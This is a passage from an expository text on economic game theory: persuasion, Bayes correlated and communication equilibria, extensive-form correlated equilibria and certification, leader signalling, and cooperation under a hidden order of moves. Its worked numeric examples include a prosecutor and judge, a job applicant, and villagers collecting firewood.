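Unlike the earlier leaders with one follower, the prosecutor needs messages. If she could choose the probability of guilt, as a leader chooses the probabilities of her own actions, she would set it to 1/2 and win every case. But the prior is fixed at 0.3, and an investigation can only split it into beliefs with that average. Here the judge assigns guilt a probability of 1/2 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that every split with the right average results from some investigation. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) treats leadership games and persuasion as versions of one model, in which only persuasion has a constraint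 on the average.

### Outcomes for every possible source of information

Bayes correlated equilibrium is useful even when there is no mediator who knows the state. In a game with private signals, a strategy names an action for every signal a player might receive, and a Bayes Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, prove that the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayes Nash equilibrium when the players have the given signals and possibly others as well. One direction of the proof uses the earlier argument that a mediator can replace any device's signals with recommendations. The other direction uses the recommendations as the extra signals.

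An observer who knows the basic game can therefore bound the players' behaviour without knowing what they have learned. If 0.3 is the correct prior, the judge convicts with probability at most 60%, whatever he has read or heard about the case. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) uses the theorem to study auctions without assuming exactly what the bidders know.

With several players, it also matters whether they learn the same things. In an example from Bergemann and Morris, two firms decide whether to invest, and a government wants as much investment as possible. The good and bad states are equally likely. Suppose investing pays 0.4 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and each firm gains an extra 0.1 if both invest. The government recommends investing whenever the state is good, and as often as it can when the state is bad. With public recommendations,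 it can get each firm to invest in the bad state with probability 5/9. With private recommendations that never tell both firms to invest in the bad state, the probability is at most 1/2. If each firm instead loses 0.1 when both invest, the same kind of private recommendations achieves 3/10 and public ones achieve 3/11. The ranking changes because investing together in the bad state reduces each firm's loss in the first case and increases it in the second.

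The theorem covers what can happen, so it assumes that the players choose the equilibrium that produces a given outcome. Bergemann and Morris show how much this can matter. Suppose each of two investors usually gets 1/2 if both invest and loses 1 by investing alone. In a good state, which has probability 1%, investing always pays 1/2. Only the first investor knows the state, and a designer wants both to invest. If the investors play the equilibrium she prefers, both always invest and she doesn't need to tell them anything. If they play the one she likes least, she can get them to invest with a probability of only about 2%, by sending vague messages. The first investor always invests in the good state, so the second also invests when his message makes that state likely enough. The first investor then sometimes invests in the bad state too, because she thinks it likely that the second has received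 such a message, and so on.

### Why better information shrinks the set

Suppose a witness testifies before the prosecutor investigates, and the testimony is correct with probability 0.8. The prosecutor hears it and can adapt her recommendations to it. Testimony against the defendant raises the judge's belief in guilt to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so he convicts without her help. The probability that the defendant is guilty but the testimony favours him is 0.06, and the prosecutor can add at most twice that to the probability of conviction. The maximum probability of conviction is therefore 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.5, down from 0.6 without the witness.

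The testimony also limits a designer who wants acquittals. Without it she could prevent every conviction by revealing nothing, but with it the judge convicts with probability at least 0.1. If the witness is right with probability q, and q is at least 0.7, the probability of conviction must lie between q − 0.7 and 1.3 − q. At q = 1 it must be 0.3. A witness who is right less than 70% of the time does not shrink the set of possible outcomes, because a judge with no other information would acquit whatever that witness said.

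Giving players more information at the start adds no Bayes correlated equilibrium outcomes, because the definition already allows for any additional information they might get. It only splits each obedience constraint into separate ones for each thing the player might learn, as a partial leak does in Chicken. By contrast, information normally helps a person who decides alone, because it lets them fit their choices to the state better.

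David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that, for a single player, one source of information is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Bergemann and Morris show that this condition is also equivalent to every Bayes correlated equilibrium under the first source being one under the second, in every decision problem.

Individual sufficiency is a way of ordering information structures when there are several players. Structure A is individually sufficient for structure B if signals from both can be drawn jointly so that a player who knows their signal from A learns nothing more about the state or the others' signals from A by also seeing their signal from B. This holds exactly when, in every basic game, A's set of Bayes correlated equilibria is contained in B's. Economists can use this result to test what players knew.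 If observed behaviour lies outside the set for some structure, then the players did not have at least that much information, or the model of the game is wrong. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) develops tests on this basis.

The ordering depends on what each player knows separately. Suppose two jurors each see one coin, and the coins match exactly when the defendant is guilty. Each coin shows heads half the time whether or not he is guilty, so neither juror learns anything about his guilt alone, though together they could work out whether he is guilty. The set of Bayes correlated equilibria is therefore the same as if they had seen no coins.

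### A mediator who has to ask

The prosecutor could reach 50% only because she knew the testimony. Suppose instead that the judge heard the witness in private and the prosecutor has to ask him what the witness said. A judge who truthfully reports testimony against the defendant is always told to convict, so he learns nothing and is right 63% of the time. He does better by lying. The prosecutor then recommends conviction whenever the defendant is guilty but in only 11% of cases when the defendant is innocent, so a judge who follows her recommendations is right 96% of the time.

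To keep the judge honest, the prosecutor has to reveal less when he reports testimony that favours the defendant. In that case, her best rule recommends conviction with probability 4/9 if the defendant is guilty and 1/21 if the defendant is innocent. When the judge reports testimony against the defendant, she always recommends conviction. The probability of conviction falls to 13/30, or about 43%.

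In this case she does not need to ask, because she can run an investigation that produces strong evidence with the same probabilities, 4/9 and 1/21, and show the judge the result. If the testimony was against the defendant, the judge convicts whatever the evidence, though he is indifferent when it is weak. If the testimony was favourable, he convicts only on strong evidence. Bergemann and Morris prove the same equivalence for one firm with two actions and two states. The equivalence can fail with more actions, states or players.

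The prosecutor's recommendations could still depend on whether the defendant was guilty. In a communication equilibrium, a concept that Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed in the 1980s, the mediator knows only what the players report. Each player reports a signal, and the mediator draws recommendations from a published rule σ that depends on the reports. The rule is a communication equilibrium if, for every player i, every true signal tᵢ, every false report t′ᵢ and every way δ of replacing recommended actions with others,

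Σ P(t, θ) × σ(a, s | t) × uᵢ(a, s, θ) ≥ Σ P(t, θ) × σ(a, s | t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ) × uᵢ(δ(a), s, θ),

where t₋ᵢ stands for the others' signals and both sums run over a, s, t₋ᵢ and θ. Honesty and obedience must together be at least as good as any combination of lying and disobeying. It is not enough to rule out each separately, because a player may gain only by lying and then ignoring the advice that the lie produces.

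### Forges's five definitions

A mediator who cannot ask players about their signals can only give each player a plan that names an action for every signal the player might have. Forges compared this and other forms of mediation in *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information* (1993). In Bergemann and Morris's restatement, the definitions differ in what the mediator knows and what the players learn. In all five, the mediator knows nothing about the state beyond what the players' combined signals reveal.

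| Definition | The mediator | Each player must be willing to |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian solution | knows all the players' signals | obey |
| Belief-invariant Bayesian solution | knows all the signals, but a player's recommendation must reveal nothing about the others' signals | obey |
| Agent normal form correlated equilibrium | does not know the signals and draws a plan for each player, who sees only the action for their own signal | obey |
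| Communication equilibrium | knows only what the players report | report honestly and obey |
| Strategic form correlated equilibrium | does not know the signals and draws a plan for each player, who sees all of it | obey |

Strategic form correlated equilibrium is the most demanding of these concepts, because each player sees their whole plan, including what the mediator would have recommended after a different signal. Such a player can make every deviation available to a player who sees only part of the plan, or who lies to learn a different part. Every strategic form correlated equilibrium is therefore also an agent normal form correlated equilibrium and a communication equilibrium. Agent normal form correlated equilibria are belief-invariant, because a mediator who does not know the signals cannot reveal them. All of these are Bayesian solutions, and Bayesian solutions are Bayes correlated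 equilibria, in which the mediator may also know the state. Forges's examples show that no other inclusions hold in general.

A game with two coins shows how several of the definitions differ. Each player privately sees the toss of a fair coin and then picks left or right. Both get 1 if they pick the same side, unless both coins landed heads, in which case they get 1 only if they pick different sides. A mediator who knows the coins can choose player 1's side at random and give player 2 the side that wins. Each player's recommendation is equally likely to be left or right whatever the coins show, so the scheme is belief-invariant. The players always win, so they have no reason to lie about their coins, and the scheme is also a communication equilibrium. If the mediator draws plans without knowing the coins, the players win at most three-quarters of the time. To win in all three cases where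 they should match, both players must pick the same side whatever their coins show, so they lose when both coins land heads.

Forges argued in 1993 that the agent normal form version of correlated equilibrium extends Aumann's theorem that rational players with a common prior reach a correlated equilibrium. She re-examined some of the definitions in a later paper, *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (Forges, 2006), because of a mistake in the 1993 paper. Bergemann and Morris consider a belief-invariant version of Bayes correlated equilibrium the right one for extending Aumann's theorem, since it lets players correlate their actions without changing what they believe about the state or about each other's beliefs.

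### Leaders who both act and signal

A leader can commit to both a mixed strategy and a signalling scheme, which sends each follower a message that depends on the action she draws. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this gives her no more power than committing to a joint distribution and recommending actions, as the refuge manager did. Xu, Freeman and colleagues (*Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, 2016) show that such messages can help a leader even with only one follower when either of them has private information.

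Li and Zhu (2022), in *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry*, give an example in which a large firm wants to keep a start-up out of the market. The start-up sells product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45, and only the start-up knows which. The firm can target one product. If the start-up stays out, it gets 0 and the firm gets 1. If it enters, the firm gets 0, and the start-up loses 1 if the firm has targeted its product. Otherwise the start-up gains 2 with product 1 or 1 with product 2.

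The firm has to target product 1 with probability at least 2/3 to deter a start-up with that product, and product 2 with probability at least 1/2 to deter one with product 2. It cannot do both, so its best mixed strategy deters only the more likely type, for a payoff of 0.55.

Now suppose the firm tosses a coin to choose which product to target and also sends the start-up a message. It always tells a start-up with product 2 to stay out. This message reveals nothing about the target, and the start-up obeys. The firm tells a start-up with product 1 to stay out whenever it has targeted product 1, and half the time when it has not. When told to stay out, that start-up puts probability 2/3 on the firm having targeted its product, so it obeys. It therefore stays out three times in four, and the firm gets 0.45 + 0.55 × 3/4 = 0.8625.

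The scheme fails if the firm has to ask which product the start-up sells. A start-up with product 2 can claim to sell product 1 and then do the opposite of what the firm recommends. If the firm tells it to stay out, the firm has probably targeted product 1, so the start-up enters. This strategy earns it 1/4 on average instead of 0.

The firm can restore honest reporting by making its own action depend on the report. If the start-up reports product 1, the firm tells it to stay out with probability 9/11 and, when it does, targets product 1 with probability 2/3. Otherwise the firm targets product 2 and tells the start-up to enter. If the start-up reports product 2, the firm tells it to stay out with probability 8/11 and, when it does, targets each product with equal probability. Otherwise the firm targets product 1 and tells the start-up to enter. Neither type can gain by lying or disobeying,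 and the firm's payoff is 0.55 × 9/11 + 0.45 × 8/11, or about 0.78. No scheme that relies on the start-up's report can give the firm more.

Myerson proposed linear programs for problems of this kind in 1982. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends his method to leaders with infinitely many strategies and gives one polynomial-time algorithm for leadership, persuasion and contracts. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that finding the best single mixed strategy against a follower of unknown type is NP-hard. The problem is therefore easier for a leader who can ask the follower for his type and tailor her strategy to the answer. She also never gets a lower payoff than she would by committing to a single strategy.

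## Games with several moves

In the games so far, each player acted once, though some first reported to the mediator or the leader. When players move in turn, a mediator can reveal the whole plan at the start or one move at a time, and the timing affects which outcomes the players will accept.

### Trees, information sets and plans

A sequential game, also called an extensive-form game, is a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, and each end point lists the players' payoffs. An information set is a group of branching points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart.

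The standard example comes from von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*. In the version by Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, chance makes a job applicant strong or weak with equal probability. The applicant knows her type and sends the company either an eager or a generic cover letter. The company reads the letter but does not see her type, and then accepts or rejects her. The choice of letter has no effect on the payoffs, which are as follows, with the applicant's first:

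| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Weak** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

The applicant has two information sets, one for each type. The company moves at four points of the tree, one for each combination of type and letter, but it has only two information sets, one for each letter.

A player has perfect recall if they never forget what they have observed or done. The company has perfect recall here. If the company itself had chosen the applicant's type at the start and could no longer tell the types apart when the letter arrived, it would have forgotten its own move. The concepts below assume perfect recall.

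A plan names an action for each of a player's information sets, such as "eager if strong, generic if weak". The applicant and the company have four plans each, so the game has 16 combinations of plans. Each additional information set with two actions doubles a player's number of plans, so the payoff table soon becomes unmanageable as the tree grows.

### Advice at the start and advice on arrival

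The simplest way to extend correlated equilibrium to a game tree is to treat whole plans as actions. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), the mediator draws a combination of plans and tells each player their entire plan before play starts. Each player must be willing to follow that plan.

In every NFCE of the job game, the company rejects everybody. An applicant who knows her plan can work out how likely the company is to accept each letter. Whatever her type, she wants to send the letter with the better chance. She will therefore follow the plan only if it has both types send a letter with the better chance, so the company accepts strong and weak applicants with the same probability, α. The company's expected payoff is then 5α + 6(1 − α) = 6 − α. It can get 6 by rejecting everybody, so α must be zero.

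Von Stengel and Forges proposed the extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), in which the mediator still draws complete plans before play, but a player learns each recommended action only on reaching the information set where it applies. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) compares the recommendations to sealed envelopes that the player opens one at a time on reaching each information set.

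In the job game, the mediator can use the letters as a password. A coin toss decides which letter the company will accept, and the company rejects the other. The mediator tells a strong applicant to send the password. A second coin toss decides which letter a weak applicant should send. Everybody is willing to obey:

- A strong applicant gets 4 by sending the password and 0 by sending the other letter.
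- A weak applicant does not know whether her letter is the password. Either letter gets her accepted with probability 1/2, so she expects 3 whichever she sends.
- A company that hears "accept" thinks the applicant is strong with probability 2/3, since strong applicants always send the password and weak ones send it half the time. Accepting gives it 20/3, or about 6.67, and rejecting gives it 6.
- A company that hears "reject" knows that the applicant is weak, and it gets 6 by rejecting and 0 by accepting.

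The applicant's expected payoff is 3.5 and the company's is 6.5. Their total of 10 is the highest possible, because accepting a strong applicant yields a total of 14 and every other outcome yields 6.

The same draw fails if the applicant sees her whole plan. A weak applicant could then read which letter she would have sent if she were strong. That letter is the password, so she would send it too. Accepting an applicant would be worth only 5 to the company, so it would reject everybody.

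### Four equilibrium concepts

A player who disobeys in a sequential game may want to change several later moves as well. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) states the EFCE condition in terms of trigger deviations, a formulation due to Celli and colleagues. The deviating player obeys until reaching an information set I and hearing a recommendation a, and from then on follows some other plan ρ. Let μ(π) be the probability that the mediator draws the combination of plans π, and let Uᵢ be player i's expected payoff, averaged over chance moves. The distribution μ is an EFCE if, for every player i and every I, a and ρ,

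Σ μ(π) × [Uᵢ(π) − Uᵢ(π with ρ from I onwards)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations in which player i's plan has action a at I. Plays that never reach I contribute nothing, because both terms are then the same.

Even in a game with one player, a deviation may help only if it changes later moves too. Suppose a player can stop and get 1, or continue to a choice between left, which gives 0, and right, which gives 2. A mediator recommends stopping, and would recommend left at the second choice. Changing only the first move gives the player 0, and changing only the second has no effect, but changing both gives 2. This recommendation is therefore not an EFCE. It does satisfy agent-form correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition that every EFCE meets. That condition treats each information set as a separate agent, so no one can change two moves together.

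Coarse versions ask players to agree before they hear the advice, as in one-shot games. As Farina and Sandholm (2020) explain in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, a player who refuses gets no further recommendations. With two possible times for revealing advice and two for deciding whether to follow it, there are four concepts:

| | The mediator reveals a whole plan at the start | The mediator reveals each move on arrival |
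|---|---|---|
| **Players decide after seeing the advice** | Normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) | Extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) |
| **Players decide before seeing the advice** | Normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE) | Extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE) |

Every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE, and the four concepts form a chain:

NFCE ⊆ EFCE ⊆ EFCCE ⊆ NFCCE.

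Each step removes some ways to deviate. As in Forges's comparison, a player who knows their whole plan can make every deviation available to a player who sees only part of it. A player who has seen the next recommendation can do whatever they could have done without seeing it. A player who can refuse on reaching any information set can also refuse at all of them from the start, which is the only way to refuse in an NFCCE.

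The job game shows that NFCE and EFCE differ, and also that NFCCE and EFCCE differ. Suppose the mediator uses the password scheme, but gives the password to a weak applicant only one time in six. Before learning her type, the applicant expects 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 6 × 1/6 = 2.5 from agreeing. If she refuses, any letter she sends is the password half the time, so she again expects 2.5. She is willing to agree at the start, so the scheme is an NFCCE. It is not an EFCCE, because an applicant who has learned that she is weak expects 1 from agreeing and 3 from refusing.

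EFCE and EFCCE coincide in the job game, since each player makes a single choice between two actions. Cheval and colleagues give a game with three actions in which they differ. Two players move in turn, and player 2 does not see player 1's move. Each chooses d, s or l. If either chooses d, both get 2. If one chooses s and the other l, they get 5 and 1 respectively. If both choose s or both choose l, they each get 0. Suppose the mediator picks (s, l) or (l, s) with equal probability. Each player expects 3 from following the mediator, 2.5 from refusing and playing s, and 2 from refusing and playing d, so the distribution is an EFCCE. It is not an EFCE, because a player told to play l knows they will get 1 and prefers d. The same example refutes a claim in earlier work that every NFCCE is an agent-form correlated equilibrium.

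### A mediator who listens

The password scheme works only if a weak applicant cannot open the envelope meant for a strong one. If the mediator has to ask the applicant for her type, a weak applicant will say she is strong and receive the password.

In the sequential version of communication equilibrium, players report to the mediator before each move, and the mediator remembers all the reports. Players may lie or stay silent, so the password scheme fails in the job game. A weak applicant can always report that she is strong and behave as a strong one would. In equilibrium the company must therefore accept both types equally often, and by the same calculation as for an NFCE, it accepts nobody.

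In certification equilibria, which Forges and Frédéric Koessler introduced for games with private information, some messages are available only to players with particular information, and so prove something about the sender. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, extend the idea to sequential games. In their full-certification equilibrium, players can withhold their information but cannot misstate it. For example, an applicant might have to show the mediator either a certified transcript or nothing.

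The mediator can then tell the company to accept applicants with strong transcripts and reject everyone else. A weak applicant gains nothing by hiding her transcript, since silence also leads to rejection. The company now gets 10 from a strong applicant and 6 from a weak one, or 8 on average. The following table gives the best result for the company under each concept:

| Concept | Strong applicants accepted | Weak applicants accepted | Applicant's payoff | Company's payoff |
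|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCE | Never | Never | 0 | 6 |
| Communication equilibrium | Never | Never | 0 | 6 |
| EFCE and EFCCE | Always | 1/2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| NFCCE | Always | 1/6 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Full-certification equilibrium | Always | Never | 2 | 8 |

The revelation principle lets a theorist consider only mediators who ask for honest reports and recommend actions, but it can fail when players can prove only part of their information. Zhang and Sandholm's version assumes that a player who can pass as having some other information can also send every message available to a player who really has it. This assumption fails if, for example, a weak applicant can fake an average transcript and an average applicant can fake a strong one, but a weak applicant cannot fake a strong one. Green and Laffont showed that without this assumption, mediators who ask for honest reports cannot achieve some outcomes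 that other mediators can.

### A mediator who forgets

EFCE and full-certification equilibrium both prevent the applicant from posing as another type, but the company does better under full certification. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difference to the mediator's memory. If the mediator in a full-certification equilibrium can remember only its earlier exchanges with the player it is advising, the result is an EFCE. Adding the coarse restrictions on when players can deviate gives EFCCE and NFCCE.

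In the job game, a forgetful mediator knows the applicant's type when advising her but has forgotten it when advising the company. The mediator tossed the coin that fixed the password before play started, so the advice to the company can depend on that toss and on the letter. It cannot depend directly on whether the applicant was weak, so a weak applicant who happens to send the password gets the job.

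No other forgetful scheme keeps out more weak applicants while accepting every strong one. Whatever the mediator draws, the company must accept the letter that a strong applicant sends. One of the two letters is therefore accepted at least half the time, and a weak applicant can always send that one. A mediator with a memory can do better by telling the company to reject a weak applicant whatever letter she sends.

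A mediator with memory can always ignore other players' reports, so every EFCE outcome is also a full-certification outcome. Zhang and Sandholm obtain a family of 16 equilibrium concepts by varying the mediator's memory and knowledge, the players' ability to lie, and when they can deviate. In some of these, the mediator learns each player's information without asking, like the prosecutor who knew the testimony.

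They argue that many applications used to motivate correlated equilibrium, such as a ride-sharing company that directs its drivers, call for communication or certification equilibria instead. A company that receives reports from its drivers has no reason to forget them, and requiring it to forget also makes the best equilibrium hard to compute. The argument is weaker for a device that only issues advice, such as a set of envelopes prepared in advance, but even then something has to ensure that players open only the envelopes for the positions they have reached.

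### A leader who signals during play

A leader in a sequential game can commit to a joint distribution over plans and reveal each recommendation to the follower when he reaches the information set where it applies. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) defines a Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium as a distribution that maximises the leader's expected payoff among those under which the follower never gains by departing from a recommendation, whether at that move alone or at later ones too. *Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues) obtains it from the extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) by dropping the constraints that make the leader obey recommendations, as Conitzer and Korzhyk did for one-shot games.

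Signals can now help a leader who faces a single follower with no private information. In an example from Bošanský and colleagues, the follower first decides whether to leave or stay. If he leaves, he gets 2, and for concreteness let the leader get 0. If he stays, he chooses left or right, and the leader, who sees his choice, picks one of two outcomes. Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld, in *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, list these payoffs for the part of the game after he stays, with the leader's first:

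| Follower's choice | Leader's first option | Leader's second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Right** | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |

An ordinary commitment earns the leader at most 1. If she wants the follower to stay and go left, she has to give him at least 2, because he can get that by leaving, and she can do so only by always choosing the outcome that gives her 0. Her best commitment is to choose the outcome (1, 3) after right and (4, 0) after left, so that he stays and goes right.

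With signals, she can get 1.5. Once he has decided to stay, she tosses a coin and tells him which way to go:

- **If she says "left"**, she commits to choosing between her two options at random when he obeys, so the expected payoffs are 2 for her and 1 for him. If he goes right instead, she will choose (0, 1). He gets 1 either way, so he is willing to go left.
- **If she says "right"**, she commits to choosing (1, 3) when he obeys. If he goes left instead, she will choose (4, 0), which gives him nothing.

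Before he hears the signal, the follower expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2 from staying, the same as from leaving. The leader expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

In a one-shot game, the leader could drop whichever recommendation was worse for her and do at least as well. Here she would like to say "left" every time, but the follower would then expect only 1 from staying and would leave. The chance of hearing "right" and getting 3 keeps him in the game. He must also hear the signal only after he has decided to stay. If he knew before the first move that she would say "left", he would leave, so announcing the whole plan at the start brings her payoff back to 1.

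The threat matters as much as the timing. When the leader says "left", the follower obeys because going right would bring him only 1 instead of 3. Bošanský and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal scheme in which the leader responds to any disobedience by switching to the strategy that keeps the follower's payoff from then on as low as possible. A harsher threat lets her offer him less for obeying.

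The scheme leaves the follower indifferent both when he decides whether to stay and when he hears "left". The leader can make him strictly prefer to obey. If she says "left" with probability 0.48, and then picks (4, 0) with probability 0.48 when he obeys, he expects 1.04 from obeying instead of 1, and about 2.06 from staying instead of 2. Her payoff falls only to about 1.44.

The company in the job game can also gain by signalling. If it commits to accepting each letter with some probability, both types of applicant send whichever letter is more likely to be accepted, and the company gets at most 6. If it can also send each type a private recommendation without revealing one type's recommendation to the other, it can run the password scheme and get 6.5.

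### Threats that nobody would carry out

After the follower hears "left" and goes right, the leader has to choose (0, 1), although (1, 3) would be better for both of them. Her commitment makes this threat believable. If the follower doubts it, he will go right every time.

Correlated equilibria without a leader can also depend on threats, even though no one is committed to carrying them out. In a smaller game, player 1 can leave, which gives payoffs of (2, 5), with player 1's payoff listed first. If player 1 stays, player 2 chooses between (1, 0) and (3, 1). A mediator recommends that player 1 leave, and plans to recommend (1, 0) to player 2 if player 1 stays. Player 1 obeys because staying would bring a payoff of only 1.

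This plan satisfies all four definitions, and it is even a Nash equilibrium. Player 2's obedience constraint holds automatically, because player 2 never hears the recommendation. But if player 1 stayed, player 2 would ignore the mediator and take the payoff of 1. If player 1 foresees this, they will stay and get 3.

In *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986), Roger Myerson required that players be willing to report honestly and obey the mediator even after events that have probability zero under the mediator's plan. Ordinary conditional probabilities are undefined after such events, because computing them means dividing by zero, so Myerson added to the plan a system of conditional probabilities that covers every event. When players have nothing to report, the result is a sequential correlated equilibrium.

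He also found an equivalent test without beliefs, based on codominated actions, which generalise dominated ones. Roughly, a set of actions is codominated if, whatever probabilities the mediator uses, recommending any of them would give somebody who hears such a recommendation a reason to disobey, assuming that nobody uses a codominated action later in the game. A mediator's plan that is an ordinary equilibrium also holds up after surprises exactly when it never calls for a codominated action, even at points that play should not reach. In the small game, player 2's threat is strictly dominated once player 1 has stayed, so it is codominated and a plan that uses it fails the test.

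Codominance can also rule out an action that is not dominated. Suppose an unexpected move leads two players into the version of Chicken where player 1 drives a tank and player 1's swerving is the only dominated action. Going is a best reply for player 2 only if player 1 might swerve. Player 1 would disobey any instruction to swerve, so a mediator whose instructions are obeyed never gives one. Player 2 would then expect player 1 to go, and would disobey an instruction to go. Swerving for player 1 and going for player 2 are therefore codominated together, and a mediator cannot use either as a threat.

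*Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) takes another approach, refining EFCE by supposing that at any information set a player may, with a small probability, fail to follow the recommendation, independently of mistakes elsewhere. Every part of the tree then has some chance of being reached, so every recommendation has to be worth obeying. The refined equilibria are the limits of the equilibria with mistakes as the probability of a mistake goes to zero. In the small game, player 1 would sometimes stay by accident, and player 2 would then gain by refusing the recommendation to carry out the threat. A refined equilibrium always exists, because Nash equilibria that survive such mistakes qualify.

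The requirement that players behave optimally after surprises can also be added to Bergemann and Morris's question of what can happen when players may have extra information. *Information design in multi-stage games* (Makris and Renou, 2018) characterises the possible outcomes when players may receive further signals at every stage, about past moves as well as the state. It does this for ordinary communication equilibria and for those that meet the requirement. An analyst who ignores the requirement may count outcomes that rest only on threats nobody would carry out.

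## Hidden order of moves and imperfectly observed leaders

In the sequential games so far, the players knew the tree, including who moves after whom. A mediator who also chooses the order of moves, and keeps it secret, can get players to accept outcomes that they would otherwise reject. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
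| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so neither obeys a recommendation to cooperate. The only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, and since each player has two actions, it is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium. Leadership does not help either, because the follower defects whatever the leader commits to, and the leader then does best by defecting too.

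### Keeping the order secret

Salcedo (2012), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, describes two prisoners who hire the same lawyer. A prosecutor will offer each a shorter sentence for confessing. The lawyer schedules their meetings with the prosecutor in random order and attends both. He advises each prisoner to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, in which case he advises confessing. He tells them nothing else.

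A player who hears "cooperate" is equally likely to be moving first or second. Obeying gives 3. Defecting gives 4 if the player is moving second, because the other has already cooperated, and 1 if the player is moving first, because the mediator then tells the other to defect. Defecting therefore gives (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average, so both players cooperate. The punishment is credible because a player who hears "defect" gets 1 by obeying and 0 by cooperating.

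The scheme works with other payoffs if mutual cooperation gives each player at least the average of the payoffs from defecting alone and from mutual defection. If a lone defector got 6 instead of 4, defecting would give 3.5 on average and the scheme would fail.

The order does not have to be decided by a fair coin toss. If player 1 moves first with probability p, then defecting lowers player 1's payoff by 2 with probability p and raises it by 1 with probability 1 − p. Player 1 cooperates if 2p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/3. By symmetry, player 2 cooperates if p ≤ 2/3. Doval and Ely (2020) state these conditions for general payoffs in the supplement to *Sequential Information Design*.

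The players must not be able to work out whether they are moving first or second. If the lawyer always held the first meeting on a Monday and the second on a Tuesday, the prisoner called in on Tuesday would know that the other had stayed silent, and would confess. The prisoner called in on Monday would foresee this and confess too. The mediator also has to see what the first player does before advising the second, and the first player must not be able to undo it. Salcedo considers players who can wait to act until the mediator has left. The mediator then cannot fit the punishment to the deviation. This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only way to disobey is to defect, but it can matter in larger games. Even when these conditions hold, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to ignore the mediator has no reason to cooperate.

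### Felled trees and fallen branches

The players can do without a mediator if defections leave visible traces. Salcedo's example builds on *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma* (Nishihara, 1997), where chance sets the order of moves and the players learn something about earlier moves. Nishihara illustrates the idea in a later paper, in Japanese, with villagers who collect firewood. They may gather fallen branches, but some are tempted to cut down trees. Each household goes to the forest when its stock runs out, so nobody knows the order. Everyone who comes later can see a felled tree, but nobody can tell whether someone has gathered branches.

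Suppose every villager gathers branches until they see a felled tree, and then cuts one down too. With n villagers, the number who come after any one of them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. A villager who fells the first tree therefore faces an even chance of having 0, 1, and so on up to n − 1 others cooperate. Let f(C, k) and f(D, k) be the payoffs from cooperating and defecting when k others cooperate. Everybody cooperates if

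f(C, n − 1) ≥ (1/n) × [f(D, 0) + f(D, 1) + … + f(D, n − 1)].

With two players this is the earlier condition, 3 ≥ (1 + 4)/2. If the condition fails, some of the villagers may still cooperate. Suppose that three villagers have these payoffs:

| Others who gather branches | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gather branches** | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| **Fell a tree** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Full cooperation gives each villager 2.5, but felling the first tree gives (0 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3 on average. In one equilibrium, the first villager to arrive fells a tree and gets 6, while the other two gather branches and get 2 each. A villager who sees one felled tree is either second or third. Felling another gives her 0 if she is second, because the third villager then fells one too, and 3 if she is third. The average is 1.5, less than the 2 she gets from gathering branches. The first villager would also lose by gathering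 branches, because the second would then fell a tree and the first would get only 2.

Nishihara proves that, for any number of cooperators, letting players see how many others have defected sustains cooperation for the widest range of payoffs. The proof covers information structures that treat all players alike and equilibria in which they all use the same strategy. Every later player responds to an unplanned defection by defecting, the worst response a defector could face. Nishihara (1999), in *Stability of the cooperative equilibrium in N-person prisoners' dilemma with sequential moves*, shows that full cooperation also survives small mistakes if the payoff condition holds strictly. No group of players can gain by a joint deviation that its own members would stick to.

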